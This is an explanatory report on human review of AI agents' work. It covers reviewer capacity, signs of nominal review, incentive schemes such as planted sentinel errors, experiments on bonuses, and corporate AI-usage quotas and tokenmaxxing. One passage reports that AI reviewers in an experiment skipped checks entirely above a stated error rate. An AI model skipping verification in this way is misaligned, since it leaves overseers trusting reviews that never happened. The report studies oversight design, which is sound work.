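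*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) recommends a middle course between full review and none. People set the agent's rules in advance, including when it must stop and ask, then inspect what it did and improve the rules. Some users may already be moving in this direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often.

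Selective review is therefore defensible if the company chooses it openly. The invoice team could mark 600 invoices "not reviewed", sample some of them later, and check the other 400 properly. If reviewers click "approve" on those 600 without reading them, they save the same time, but the steward will believe that someone checked them.

### How many invoices one person can check

A careful check takes six minutes, so a reviewer who did nothing else could check 400 invoices in a 40-hour week. Few people could do that carefully. If the company instead plans on 20 hours of checking a week for each reviewer and gives them other work for the rest, one reviewer can check 200 invoices a week, and the team needs five reviewers for all 1,000. The 20 hours are an assumption, like the example's other figures. A company should test its own limit by comparing how many errors reviewers catch early and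 late in a session.

Errors also take time. If each of the 24 errors that reviewers catch takes half an hour to sort out with the supplier, and each of the six they miss takes two hours when it is discovered, that adds 24 hours a week, or nearly five for each reviewer. Bartolucci and Vivo argue more generally that AI assistance relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing the drafts and repairing the missed errors take less time than doing the work by hand.

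Five reviewers would also have no slack. Invoices arrive unevenly, and the team can't use a quiet Tuesday's spare hours on a busy Friday. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the average wait is proportional to *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), other things being equal, where *ρ* is the share of capacity in use. With six reviewers, *ρ* is 83% and the factor is 5. At 95%, the factor is 19. With five reviewers, *ρ* is 100% and the queue grows without limit. Six reviewers is therefore more realistic.

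Now suppose the company has only two reviewers, who can do 40 hours of checking between them. They have several options:

| What the two reviewers do | Hours | Errors caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Glance at all 1,000 invoices for a minute each | 17 | 3 |
| Check 400 random invoices carefully | 40 | About 10 |
| Check the 400 riskiest invoices carefully, if these contain 20 of the errors | 40 | 16 |

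A manager who insists that a person approve every invoice will probably get the first option, because only that one produces 1,000 approvals. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how review becomes nominal when reviewers consistently get more material than they can handle. A company that wants every invoice checked carefully has to limit the agent to the number its reviewers can check, which is at most 400 a week with two reviewers.

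The choice of agent also affects how much work people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. The system that needed less review may have been better at identifying its doubtful cases. *The Checking Problem* advises companies to ask vendors whether a system can detect its own errors, rather than how accurate it is.

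### Remedies and the evidence for them

Giving the agent smaller units of work is the remedy with the most support from practice. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study said that small tasks kept changes to a few files and made them easier to test. But smaller units can mean more approval requests, which tire people out. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit and present it whole. The invoice team could review one supplier's bills for the week together with the receipts, which would also make a duplicate bill easier to see. Neither group measured whether reviewers catch more errors this way.

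Yu, Jia and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too much of the agents' work, and Mitchell and colleagues also list rotation, but neither group tested it. Rotation should help if reviewers approve more over time out of habit, but if they approve more because they have learned what to trust, rotation loses that knowledge. The new reviewer must also know the work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven people in one group and six in the other. The invoice team should therefore rotate experienced clerks between checking the agent's invoices and processing some by hand, rather than bring in whoever is free.

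A third proposal is to look into long runs of approvals. A careful reviewer in the invoice team finds an error in 2.4% of checks, so the chance of finding none in 200 particular checks is 0.976^200, or about 0.8%. If the agent's error rate has dropped to 0.5%, however, the chance is about 45%, and a week with no errors found is only weak evidence of careless reviewing. The steward can test whether the reviewer was careful by having someone else check the same 200 invoices. The second reviewer should find about one error if the first was careful, and about five if the first read nothing. This takes 20 hours, so the team can't do it often, and planting errors gives a quicker answer.

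A second reviewer for every invoice costs too much. After one careful check, six errors remain in 1,000 invoices. Checking them all again costs another $5,000 and saves at most about $1,900, even if the second reviewer catches 80% of the remaining errors. For invoices where an error costs $20,000, a second check is well worth the money. A second check works best if the reviewer doesn't know what the first one decided. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. For example, a clerk might have to type in the number of cartons on the receipt before the screen shows the agent's figure. People may dislike this, as they have disliked some other designs that reduced their reliance on AI.

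Another AI system can also review the agent's work, and it doesn't get tired. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) studied CodeRabbit, an AI review product, and found that 43% of its reviews concerned functional defects, which human reviewers rarely raise. But *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted only 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers'. Someone has to sort the useful suggestions from the rest, which uses some of the time saved.

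AI reviewers can skip checks too. In Lijo's experiments, an AI reviewer that looked up every line caught all the planted errors, and one that made three lookups caught 48%. The AI reviewers nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and switched between the two at a stated error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. The invoice agent's 3% falls within that range, so a small change to the instructions about errors might stop an AI reviewer from checking.

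It seems safer to use AI review alongside human review than instead of it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors, depending on how many of the detectable errors the AI found. When people also reviewed some unflagged cases, 25 to 27 did. One weakness of combined review was that a flagged case got no further check if the person failed to correct it.

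Finally, a company can limit how much one person reviews, for example to 200 invoices a week in sessions of an hour or two. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and shifts. None of these studies tested a particular limit for people who review agents, so the support for one comes from calculations of how much one person can review and from older research on fatigue.

A reminder that the agent can fail may help, but not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest a yearly training course won't keep reviewers alert.

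### Signs that nobody is really checking

A company may not notice for months that review has become a formality, because most approvals would have been right anyway. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that scrutiny can be hollow long before any failure gets through. The steward can look for signs in the review records, though most of them have innocent explanations too:

| Sign | In the invoice team | Possible innocent explanation |
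|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter but approvals don't fall | The average check drops from six minutes to one | A new screen shows all three documents together |
| Hard cases take no longer than easy ones | A foreign freight bill takes as long as a repeat order | A specialist has already looked at it |
| Reviewers stop looking at the evidence | They approve invoices without opening the receipt | They can see receipts in another system |
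| Reviewers find fewer errors | They find five a week instead of 24 | The agent has improved |
| Other people find the errors | Suppliers report more mistakes than reviewers do | The documents themselves are wrong |
| There are more approvals than the hours allow | One person approves 600 invoices in 20 hours | None, if a careful check really takes six minutes |

Mitchell and colleagues propose several of these measures but also warn about them. The records are a form of workplace surveillance, and if managers use them to judge performance, reviewers will learn to leave the receipt open while they do something else. Mouse and keyboard activity would be an especially bad measure, because Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who caught a hidden defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking.

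A steward who sees one of these signs should therefore start by rechecking some of the approved invoices and asking the reviewers how much time they have. If one person has been approving 600 invoices a week, the most likely cause is the workload they were assigned.

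## Rewarding people for checking an agent's work

Reviewers need both enough time to check carefully and a reason to do it. Because of moral hazard, even a reviewer who is neither lazy nor biased may check less than the company would like. Economists have begun to work out how this problem changes when an AI does the task.

### Why a sensible employee checks too little

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who decides how much work to hand to an AI and how hard to look for its errors. The employee gains 8 points if a task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails, and all of their effort is subtracted from their score. The firm gains 14 or loses 12, and only 30% of the effort is subtracted from its score, for example because it pays more for a heavier workload. In the paper's main example, the employee gets 75% of tasks right by hand, and the AI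 gets 65% right with no effort from the employee. Suppose doing a task by hand takes the employee 4 points of effort.

The employee can expect 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 4 = 0.5 points from doing the task by hand. Handing it to the AI without checking the result raises this to 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1 points, but lowers the firm's payoff from 6.3 to 4.9. The employee saves four points of effort, and although the risk of failure rises from 25% to 35%, the firm bears most of the damage from a failure.

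The employee can also check the AI's work. An employee who finds an error redoes the task by hand, which loses them 4 points and works 75% of the time. Turning a failure into a success is worth 14 points to them, so finding an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 4 = 6.5 points. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so catching every error would be worth 0.35 × 6.5 ≈ 2.3 points per task to the employee and about 6.4 to the firm.

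Checking effort, *s*, runs from 0 to 1 and costs *s* points. It catches a share of the errors equal to

1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*),

where *α* is the employee's ability to verify. Each extra bit of effort catches fewer errors than the last. An employee with an ability of 1 does best with an effort of about 0.57, which catches 53% of the errors.

| What the employee does | Tasks that succeed | Employee's payoff | Firm's payoff |
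|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Uses the AI without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Uses the AI and checks (ability 1) | 79% | 3.7 | 8.1 |

The first moment of checking is the most productive, and it earns the employee 4.55*α* points for each point of effort. An employee whose ability *α* is below 1/4.55, or about 0.22, therefore does best not to check at all. If *α* is between 0.22 and about 0.38, the employee checks so lightly that the firm was better off before it had the AI.

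Even the skilled checker stops checking sooner than is best for the firm. If the checker made the maximum effort, the firm would get 8.9 points instead of 8.1, and the checker would lose only about 0.1. A small reward could therefore help the firm a lot if the firm could tie it to the right thing.

### Why behaviour can change abruptly

Effort rises gradually from zero at an ability of 0.22, with no sudden change there. The amount the employee delegates does change abruptly, because in the model the gain from delegating is proportional to the share of work delegated. If the AI is slightly better for the employee on one task, it is slightly better on every similar task, so the employee delegates either everything or nothing.

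An employee who can't check the AI's work at all gets 3.1 points by delegating to it, or 4.5 points minus the effort by working by hand, so the two options are equal when the effort amounts to 1.4 points. A slightly busier month could raise the effort from 1.39 to 1.41. The employee would then switch from doing everything by hand to delegating everything, and the firm's payoff would fall from about 7.1 to 4.9.

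Improvements can lower the firm's payoff for the same reason. Suppose the manual cost is 1 and the AI succeeds 65% of the time, so an employee who can't check its work prefers to work by hand. If the success rate rises to 70%, the employee switches to the AI and the firm's payoff drops from 7.2 to 6.2. Better checking ability can also lower the payoff slightly. At the same manual cost, an employee whose ability passes 0.35 switches to delegating everything and checking it fairly hard, and the firm gets 7.0 instead of 7.2.

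Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible. They also show that the jump becomes a gradual change if partial delegation has its own costs, though the general pattern remains. The most important assumption is that the AI is less accurate than the employee. In the first example, the firm would gain even from unchecked delegation if the AI got more than about 70% of tasks right. The invoice agent is accurate 97% of the time, so the company is probably right to hand over the processing and still has to decide how much checking to pay for.

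To show how a company might fit the model to its own data, Huang and colleagues used 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. The clinician got 17 entirely right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician with the AI's help got 15 in about a third less time. One person's results can't test the theory, but they illustrate the trade-off it describes.

### Why care gets more expensive as the agent improves

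Paying employees more when the work is right can make them check more carefully but leave the firm worse off. In the model, suppose the firm gives up one of its 14 points so that the skilled checker gains 9 from a success instead of 8. The checker's effort rises from 0.57 to 0.63, but the firm's payoff falls from 8.1 to 7.5 because it pays the extra point on every success, including tasks the AI would have got right anyway.

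Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described the general problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). The more reliable an AI is, the more an employer has to pay to keep someone checking it. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager might respond by delaying adoption of the AI, by relying on it entirely and accepting some failures, or by choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. An AI costs less to supervise when people can predict which tasks it will fail at than when its rare errors could be anywhere.

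Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the result. Let *p* be the AI's error rate and *e* the reviewer's effort, which in their simplest example is also the share of errors the reviewer catches. The effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2. An output ends up wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it. If the company pays *R* for each correct output, the reviewer's expected payoff is

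*R* × (1 − *p*(1 − *e*)) − *e*²/2.

A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected reward at a rate of *R* × *p* and the cost at a rate of *e*. The reviewer stops adding effort when the two rates are equal, so the company has to set *R* = *e*/*p*.

Suppose the company wants an effort of 0.8, which would catch 80% of errors, as in the invoice team. It must pay 0.8/0.03, or about 27, per correct task if the agent is wrong 3% of the time, and 160 if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. The effort costs the reviewer only 0.32, and almost all the pay is for outputs that were already right before the review.

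The team's reviewers already earn a wage for the six minutes a check takes. But suppose they find close attention tedious enough to want another $1 per invoice, which makes 0.32 points worth $1. The company would then have to pay $83 for every correct invoice at the 3% error rate. At a 0.5% error rate it would have to pay $500, which is more than an uncaught error costs.

Yin and colleagues prove that as the agent's error rate, *p*, approaches zero, the required pay grows without limit under any rule that depends only on whether outputs are correct. Such rules include random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons with other reviewers. If pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs, it must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*, so it rises at least sixfold when the error rate falls from 3% to 0.5%. For more complicated rules and reviewers who don't mind risk, the proven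 minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*, which rises by about half over the same range.

The result for complicated rules is also weaker than it seems, because the proof requires one fixed rule to work at every error rate. A company can change the rule when its agent improves. At an error rate of 0.5%, it could offer a single bonus of 195 for a batch of 200 outputs without an error. Under the same assumptions, the reviewer would again do best by choosing an effort of 0.8, and the expected cost of the bonus would be 0.8 per output instead of 160. But the company would have to check whether all 200 outputs were right, which means repeating the review. A reviewer who made the desired effort would also still lose the bonus on about 18% of batches.

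### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues' solution is the sentinel task, in which the company deliberately includes an AI error. A share *ρ* of the tasks are sentinels, and the reviewer earns a bonus *b* for each one they correct. The reviewer can't tell which tasks are sentinels, so they have to check every task equally carefully. A little more effort now raises the expected bonus at a rate of *ρ* × *b*, however rarely the AI makes its own mistakes.

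With sentinels at 5% of tasks and a bonus of 16, the reviewer chooses an effort of 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. The company pays only for the sentinels the reviewer corrects, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.8 × 16 = 0.64 per task. For the invoice team, this means a $50 bonus for each planted error the reviewer finds, or an average of $2 per invoice.

| Per invoice | Agent wrong 3% of the time | Agent wrong 0.5% of the time |
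|---|---|---|
| Reward needed if pay depends on accuracy | $83 | $500 |
| Expected sentinel bonus | $2 | $2 |
| Net saving from a careful check, before any bonus | $4.60 | −$3.40 |

The sentinel bonus stays the same as the agent improves, but a careful check becomes less valuable. At 0.5%, the team shouldn't pay for full review, with or without sentinels. Yin and colleagues solve the problem of motivating a reviewer, but the company still has to decide whether the review is worthwhile.

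At 3%, the scheme is affordable. The team would add about 53 sentinels a week to its 1,000 real invoices. Reviewers would catch about 42 and earn $2,100, and checking the extra invoices would cost about $265. That leaves roughly $2,200 of the $4,600 a week that full review saves, before the cost of preparing the sentinels. The team could instead plant errors in only 1% of invoices and pay $250 for each one caught. This would take ten sentinels a week, but a reviewer's income would depend more on luck.

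Sentinels also measure how many errors reviewers catch, which the company otherwise has to guess. If each of six reviewers sees about nine sentinels a week, a careful reviewer should catch about seven and one who only glances should catch about one. The catch rate may be low. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If the invoice team's reviewers also caught 44%, the break-even error rate would rise to 2.8%, and full review would save only $280 a week.

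The company also has to decide whether to pay for each sentinel or give a bonus to everyone who reaches a target. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this choice for people who compare AI answers. In the model, the employer loses out because it can't see effort directly, but checking more samples reduces the loss. If pay rises steadily with measured quality, the loss is inversely proportional to the number of checked samples, so checking four times as many cuts it to about a quarter. With an all-or-nothing bonus, the loss falls only a little faster than the inverse of the square root of that number, so the same increase cuts it to a little under half. This favours paying for each sentinel.

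### What could go wrong with sentinels

Yin and colleagues assume that a reviewer's pay for a task can't go below zero. If it could, much of the paradox would disappear. The company could pay 0.48 per task and deduct 27 for each error that got through. The reviewer would again choose an effort of 0.8 and lose 0.16 per task on average to deductions. The remaining 0.32 would exactly compensate for the effort. This would cost the company half as much as the sentinels. At an error rate of 0.5%, the deduction would be 160, but the reviewer would still lose 0.16 per task on average.

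The model also assumes that money is the only motive. Suppose a reviewer takes enough pride in the work to make an effort of 0.6 without a bonus. If the effects of pride and money simply add up, the sentinel bonus has to supply only the remaining 0.2, so it can fall from 16 to 4. The Wharton summary warns that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails, but gives no observations of reviewers to support this.

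Sentinels work only if they look like ordinary tasks. If a reviewer can partly recognise them, the reviewer might think an ordinary-looking invoice has a 4% chance of being a sentinel instead of 5%, and effort on those invoices would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. A reviewer who can pick out every sentinel has no reason under the scheme to check anything else. Yin and colleagues recommend reusing real AI mistakes that someone has corrected. The invoice team could show an old short delivery with the agent's original, wrong figure, though a clerk may remember the supplier. Inventing errors is easier, but if the errors were as obvious as a price of $80,000 for a carton, reviewers would learn to look only for absurd numbers.

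A reviewer could also collect every bonus by rejecting every invoice. The company should therefore pay the bonus only when the reviewer gives the correct figure, and should track how often reviewers reject good invoices.

No sentinel should reach a supplier. If a reviewer approves one by mistake, the payment system must stop it, and the agent must not email anyone about the missing cartons. The surest safeguard is to keep sentinels in a copy of the review screen that has no connection to the bank. The team also has to leave sentinels out when it estimates the agent's error rate, because counting them would make a good agent look less accurate than it is.

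Planted errors may make people think worse of the agent. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid an average of 27 cents to use the AI after seeing it make one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the invoice agent is wrong 0.5% of the time and 5% of invoices are sentinels, reviewers will see about 11 times as many errors as the agent makes. They may also resent being tested. The company should tell them that sentinels exist, which it has to do anyway for the bonus to motivate them, and reveal after each session which errors it planted.

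### Experiments with bonuses and accountability

None of these calculations shows how real people respond. The newest experiment, *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), asked 180 people to identify distorted images with the help of an AI's suggestions. Each person had five minutes for up to 30 images and could accept the AI's answer or choose one themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen it themselves. A third also earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus another 6 pence if they had chosen it themselves and the AI wasn't confident about that image.

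| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion directly | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose "solve" but gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |

The bonuses had a large effect on how people answered but little effect on how often they were right. Many people in the second group seem to have agreed with the AI and gone through the motions of solving the task to get the money. One wrote that they would "solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus" even if the AI was right. A company that pays for signs of checking should expect the same behavior.

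The targeted bonus looks more promising, especially on the images where people usually do better than the AI. But the overall gain was only one percentage point, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally be hard to distinguish from chance. Holstein and colleagues report it as highly significant after giving more weight to participants with more precise results. I would want another experiment before basing a pay scheme on it.

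Two other experiments in 2025 found no benefit from a bonus. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for correct ratings reduced the benefit that raters got from AI assistance. It didn't significantly improve their accuracy or reduce their over-reliance on the AI. The paper contrasts this with a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which larger rewards reduced over-reliance.

The largest of these experiments is also the closest to invoice checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that they were told an AI had taken from company reports. Half could win an extra £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no meaningful effect. But the incentive was weak, because someone with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence for checking ten tables, on top of a £1.95 fee.

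Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best. They corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A bonus can't give reviewers knowledge they lack. Earlier research on online piecework, which Holstein and colleagues review, likewise found that performance pay improves quality only on tasks where extra effort produces better work.

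The experiment is also relevant to the design of sentinels. When people who flagged an error had to enter the correct figure, they missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy changed little. Requiring the right figure stops a reviewer from rejecting everything, but it also makes it more tempting to let a doubtful invoice through. Whether the first three figures people saw were all right or all wrong made no clear difference to their later checking, which is reassuring about trust.

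Older studies of automation looked at accountability rather than pay. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. In a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, holding pilots accountable had no clear effect, perhaps because professionals already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experimenters held them accountable, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But those pilots may also have differed from the others in ways that explain these results.

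In a later experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI instead of the reward. He had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account, in which recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none. The result fits the contracting paradox, but it doesn't show that different pay would have kept the recruiters alert.

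### Choosing between bonuses, time, penalties and pride

Instead of paying employees more for checking, a company can make checking easier. One way is to set aside paid hours in which the reviewer has nothing else to do, though this doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will check attentively. In Huang and colleagues' model, employees below a certain level of ability don't check, and halving the burden of checking halves that threshold, from 0.22 to 0.11. Screens that make an agent's work easier to review should also help, although the one that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested saved time without making people much more accurate.

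A company that can observe checking can pay for it directly. Huang and colleagues consider a reward of 0.2 points per unit of checking effort, which raises the skilled checker's effort from 0.57 to 0.69 and the firm's payoff, after paying the reward, from 8.1 to about 8.3. Paying an extra point for every success leaves the firm with only 7.5. But effort is hard to observe, and Holstein and colleagues' participants were quick to earn a bonus for appearances. A sentinel is harder to fake because the reviewer has to find the planted error.

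Penalties appear to cost the company little, but the deductions can be large. In the invoice team, a reviewer would lose $83 for each missed error at the 3% rate and $500 at 0.5%, which is as much as the company would spend on ten hours of a reviewer's time. Many countries restrict deductions from wages, and cautious people would avoid the job or want higher pay for the risk. Worse, a reviewer who later notices that they approved a bad invoice would have a good reason to keep quiet. The company might then miss the chance to recover the money and to learn that the agent has started misreading a supplier's bills.

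*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, models legal liability for an AI system's errors. In the model, holding the system's operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. By the same reasoning, penalizing a clerk who has no time to check the agent's work would only move the loss from the company to the clerk.

Pride in the work costs an employer little, doesn't depend on measurement, and can motivate reviewers to look for errors that nobody thought to plant. But an employer can't order people to feel it, and the pilot study doesn't show how to create it. Still, reviewers are more likely to take the work seriously if they hear what happened to the errors they caught. For example, a reviewer who learns that the supplier accepted a $400 correction knows that the check was useful.

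The invoice team should probably start with protected time, then run sentinels for a month without a bonus. If reviewers catch 80% of them, spending $2,100 a week on bonuses would add nothing. If they catch far fewer, the team should look at which errors they miss. Misses in foreign freight bills suggest that reviewers need training, while random misses late in the day suggest fatigue. A bonus is worth trying only if reviewers have the time and knowledge to check but still don't.

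## Setting targets for how much people use agents

Every invoice goes to the invoice team's agent automatically. Most AI tools, though, do nothing until an employee opens them, and many employees don't. Some companies have therefore set usage targets, which require or reward a certain amount of AI use. A company may count use in queries, active days or tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, and suppliers usually charge by the token.

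### Why companies count usage

In March 2025 a large medical-device company in China opened an AI assistant to about 5,000 employees in sales, research, technical support and administration. It could search the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Yet *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 14.8% of these employees asked it anything in the first month.

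One reason is that learning takes time. Suppose a salesperson needs ten hours to learn to use the assistant well and then saves 30 to 50 minutes on each visit. They would recover the ten hours after 12 to 20 visits. The company would gladly give up those hours, but the salesperson has this month's sales to think about and can't be sure that the tool will help with their own customers. Some employees may also prefer not to find out how much of their job an AI can do.

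Ideally, a company would reward the value that people get from AI. In October 2026 an Amazon vice-president told Amazon's software engineers that this is difficult because the outcomes that matter come late, are hard to measure and are hard to separate from other trends (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). A query count is available every evening at almost no cost, but the multitask model predicts that employees will supply whatever the company counts.

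### A minimum of 200 queries a month

On 31 March 2025 the medical-device company ordered the 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short once would get a formal warning. Repeated failures would bring a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The share of employees who had ever used the assistant then rose from 14.8% to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. All the branches received the order at once, so there is no comparison group, and some of these employees might have started anyway. Even so, a rise of 31 percentage points in one month is hard to attribute to coincidence. About two fifths of the staff still hadn't asked the assistant a single question after three months of warnings and fines.

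Those who did use the assistant mostly stopped when they reached the target. Among employees who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. They also left many queries until the last few days of the month, which each accounted for 7% or 8% of the month's total, compared with about 3% for each working day early in the month. Gong and colleagues classified 31% of the queries as repeated or off-task.

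They could do this because they had the text of every query. A query counted as repeated if it exactly matched one the same employee had already submitted that month. An AI model sorted the queries into clearly work-related, weakly work-related, and personal or off-task. It took account of the employee's position, branch and department but had no access to the date or any sales figures. The off-task examples include a request for a bridegroom's speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish. Three people also sorted 1,000 random queries by hand. The model's agreement with their majority choice was 0.815, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

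The 31% is still only a rough measure of gaming. An employee who repeats a question hoping for a better answer isn't cheating. But the model counted even a single word as clearly work-related if it plainly belonged to the employee's job, so a salesperson who filled the quota by typing different product names would have looked diligent, as would one who changed a word each time they repeated a question.

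### What disappeared when the target fell to 100

After three months, the branches reported that employees found 200 queries time-consuming and difficult. Headquarters cut the requirement to 100 in July 2025, without looking at what people had been asking. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches took the memo as a new rule while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July and eight more by December. The other 15 kept enforcing the old target for the rest of the year.

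This muddle allowed Gong and colleagues to compare employees under the two targets in the same month. To see how the method works, suppose that queries per employee fall from 100 to 60 in a branch that switches, and from 100 to 90 in one that doesn't. Both branches probably lost ten queries for some common reason, such as a holiday, so the lower target accounts for the other 30. The study does this for all the branches at once by estimating

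*Y* = *α* + *λ* + *β* × *D* + error,

where *Y* is an employee's queries in a month and *D* is 1 if the employee's branch has the lower target that month and 0 if it doesn't. Each employee has their own *α*, which covers lasting differences between people. Each month has its own *λ*, which covers changes common to all branches. What remains, *β*, is the effect of the lower target.

The method assumes that without the switch, the two groups of branches would have changed in the same way. That isn't guaranteed, because nobody chose the branches at random. A well-run branch might pass on a memo quickly and also be good at selling. The data showed no sign of this, since the two groups followed similar trends before the switch, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it switched.

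| Change per employee per month under the lower target | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 (about 30%) | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | About +1% to +15% |

About 90% of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. Eleven percent of the employees who used the assistant still stopped at exactly the target of 100 queries. But 25% now submitted more than 110, whereas only 5% had submitted more than 220 before.

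Work-related queries changed little on average because two larger changes mostly offset each other. After the monthly target was cut from 200 to 100, employees who had previously come close to 200 in at least one month made about 20 fewer work-related queries a month, while everyone else made about 14 more. The higher target had therefore produced some apparently useful queries as well as the filler. Perhaps 100 seemed achievable to people who had ignored 200, which would also fit a brief rise in first-time use when branches switched to the lower target.

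The 7% rise in sales is the most surprising result and the least certain. It comes from just over 500 sales employees in eight branches. Leaving out any one branch makes little difference, but the effect is too large to explain easily. The sales staff made about 30 fewer queries a month. Even at two minutes each, that frees only an hour, less than 1% of their working time. The correlations Gong and colleagues found between sales and each type of query would predict a gain of only about 0.7%. Perhaps the rush to fill the quota had come when people were trying to close deals at the end of the month, or the branches differed in some way that the checks missed. A company that halves its own target can't count on the same gain, but the cut did no visible harm here.

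### From a chat assistant to an agent

The assistant only answered in text, and people mainly used it to look things up. Before the cut, employees in the branches that later switched to the lower target averaged about 80 requests a month for information or advice, and six or seven for a finished piece of work such as a draft or a calculation. Under the lower target, requests for finished work, which are closer to delegation, rose by about three a month, while requests for information or advice fell by 31.

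People's habit of stopping at a threshold probably carries over to agents, because it comes from the rule rather than the software. Gaming a target could do much more harm with agents, though. A pointless question to a chat assistant wastes a minute and very little computing, while a pointless agent task can run for hours and may change something along the way. If a clerk fills a quota by asking an agent to tidy the supplier records, somebody then has to check them.

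An agent's work is also harder to count. One instruction may set off hundreds of steps, so a task target encourages people to split one job into ten. A token target avoids that problem but rewards long, wasteful runs. If an agent reads the same contract five times because the instructions were vague, the employee who wrote them gets credit for all five readings.

A ranking can cause more waste than a minimum, because employees who compete for first place never have a point at which they can stop. Under the medical-device company's minimum, people had little reason to continue after 200 queries.

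### Tokenmaxxing at Meta and Amazon

In early 2026 a Meta employee built an internal ranking of the 250 colleagues who used the most tokens. It was called Claudeonomics, after the AI model Claude, and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026). Running up token use for its own sake is known as tokenmaxxing. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, which relies on reporting by The Information, put total use at 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million for each of Meta's 85,000 employees. Some employees reportedly left agents running for hours to improve their ranking.

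The ranking closed in April, two days after the story appeared. According to a notice on the page, it closed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee had taken the page down without being asked, so the closure doesn't show that Meta had decided the ranking was harmful. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had publicly endorsed heavy use, saying that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens.

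In July, 26 Meta employees sued the company over its decision to lay off about 8,000 people. They allege that Meta used several internal systems to choose whom to dismiss, including keystroke records and dashboards of token use. All 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave, and they say their scores fell while they were away. Carrier Management (2026) reports a further allegation that Meta relied on performance reviews based partly on employees' adoption of AI.

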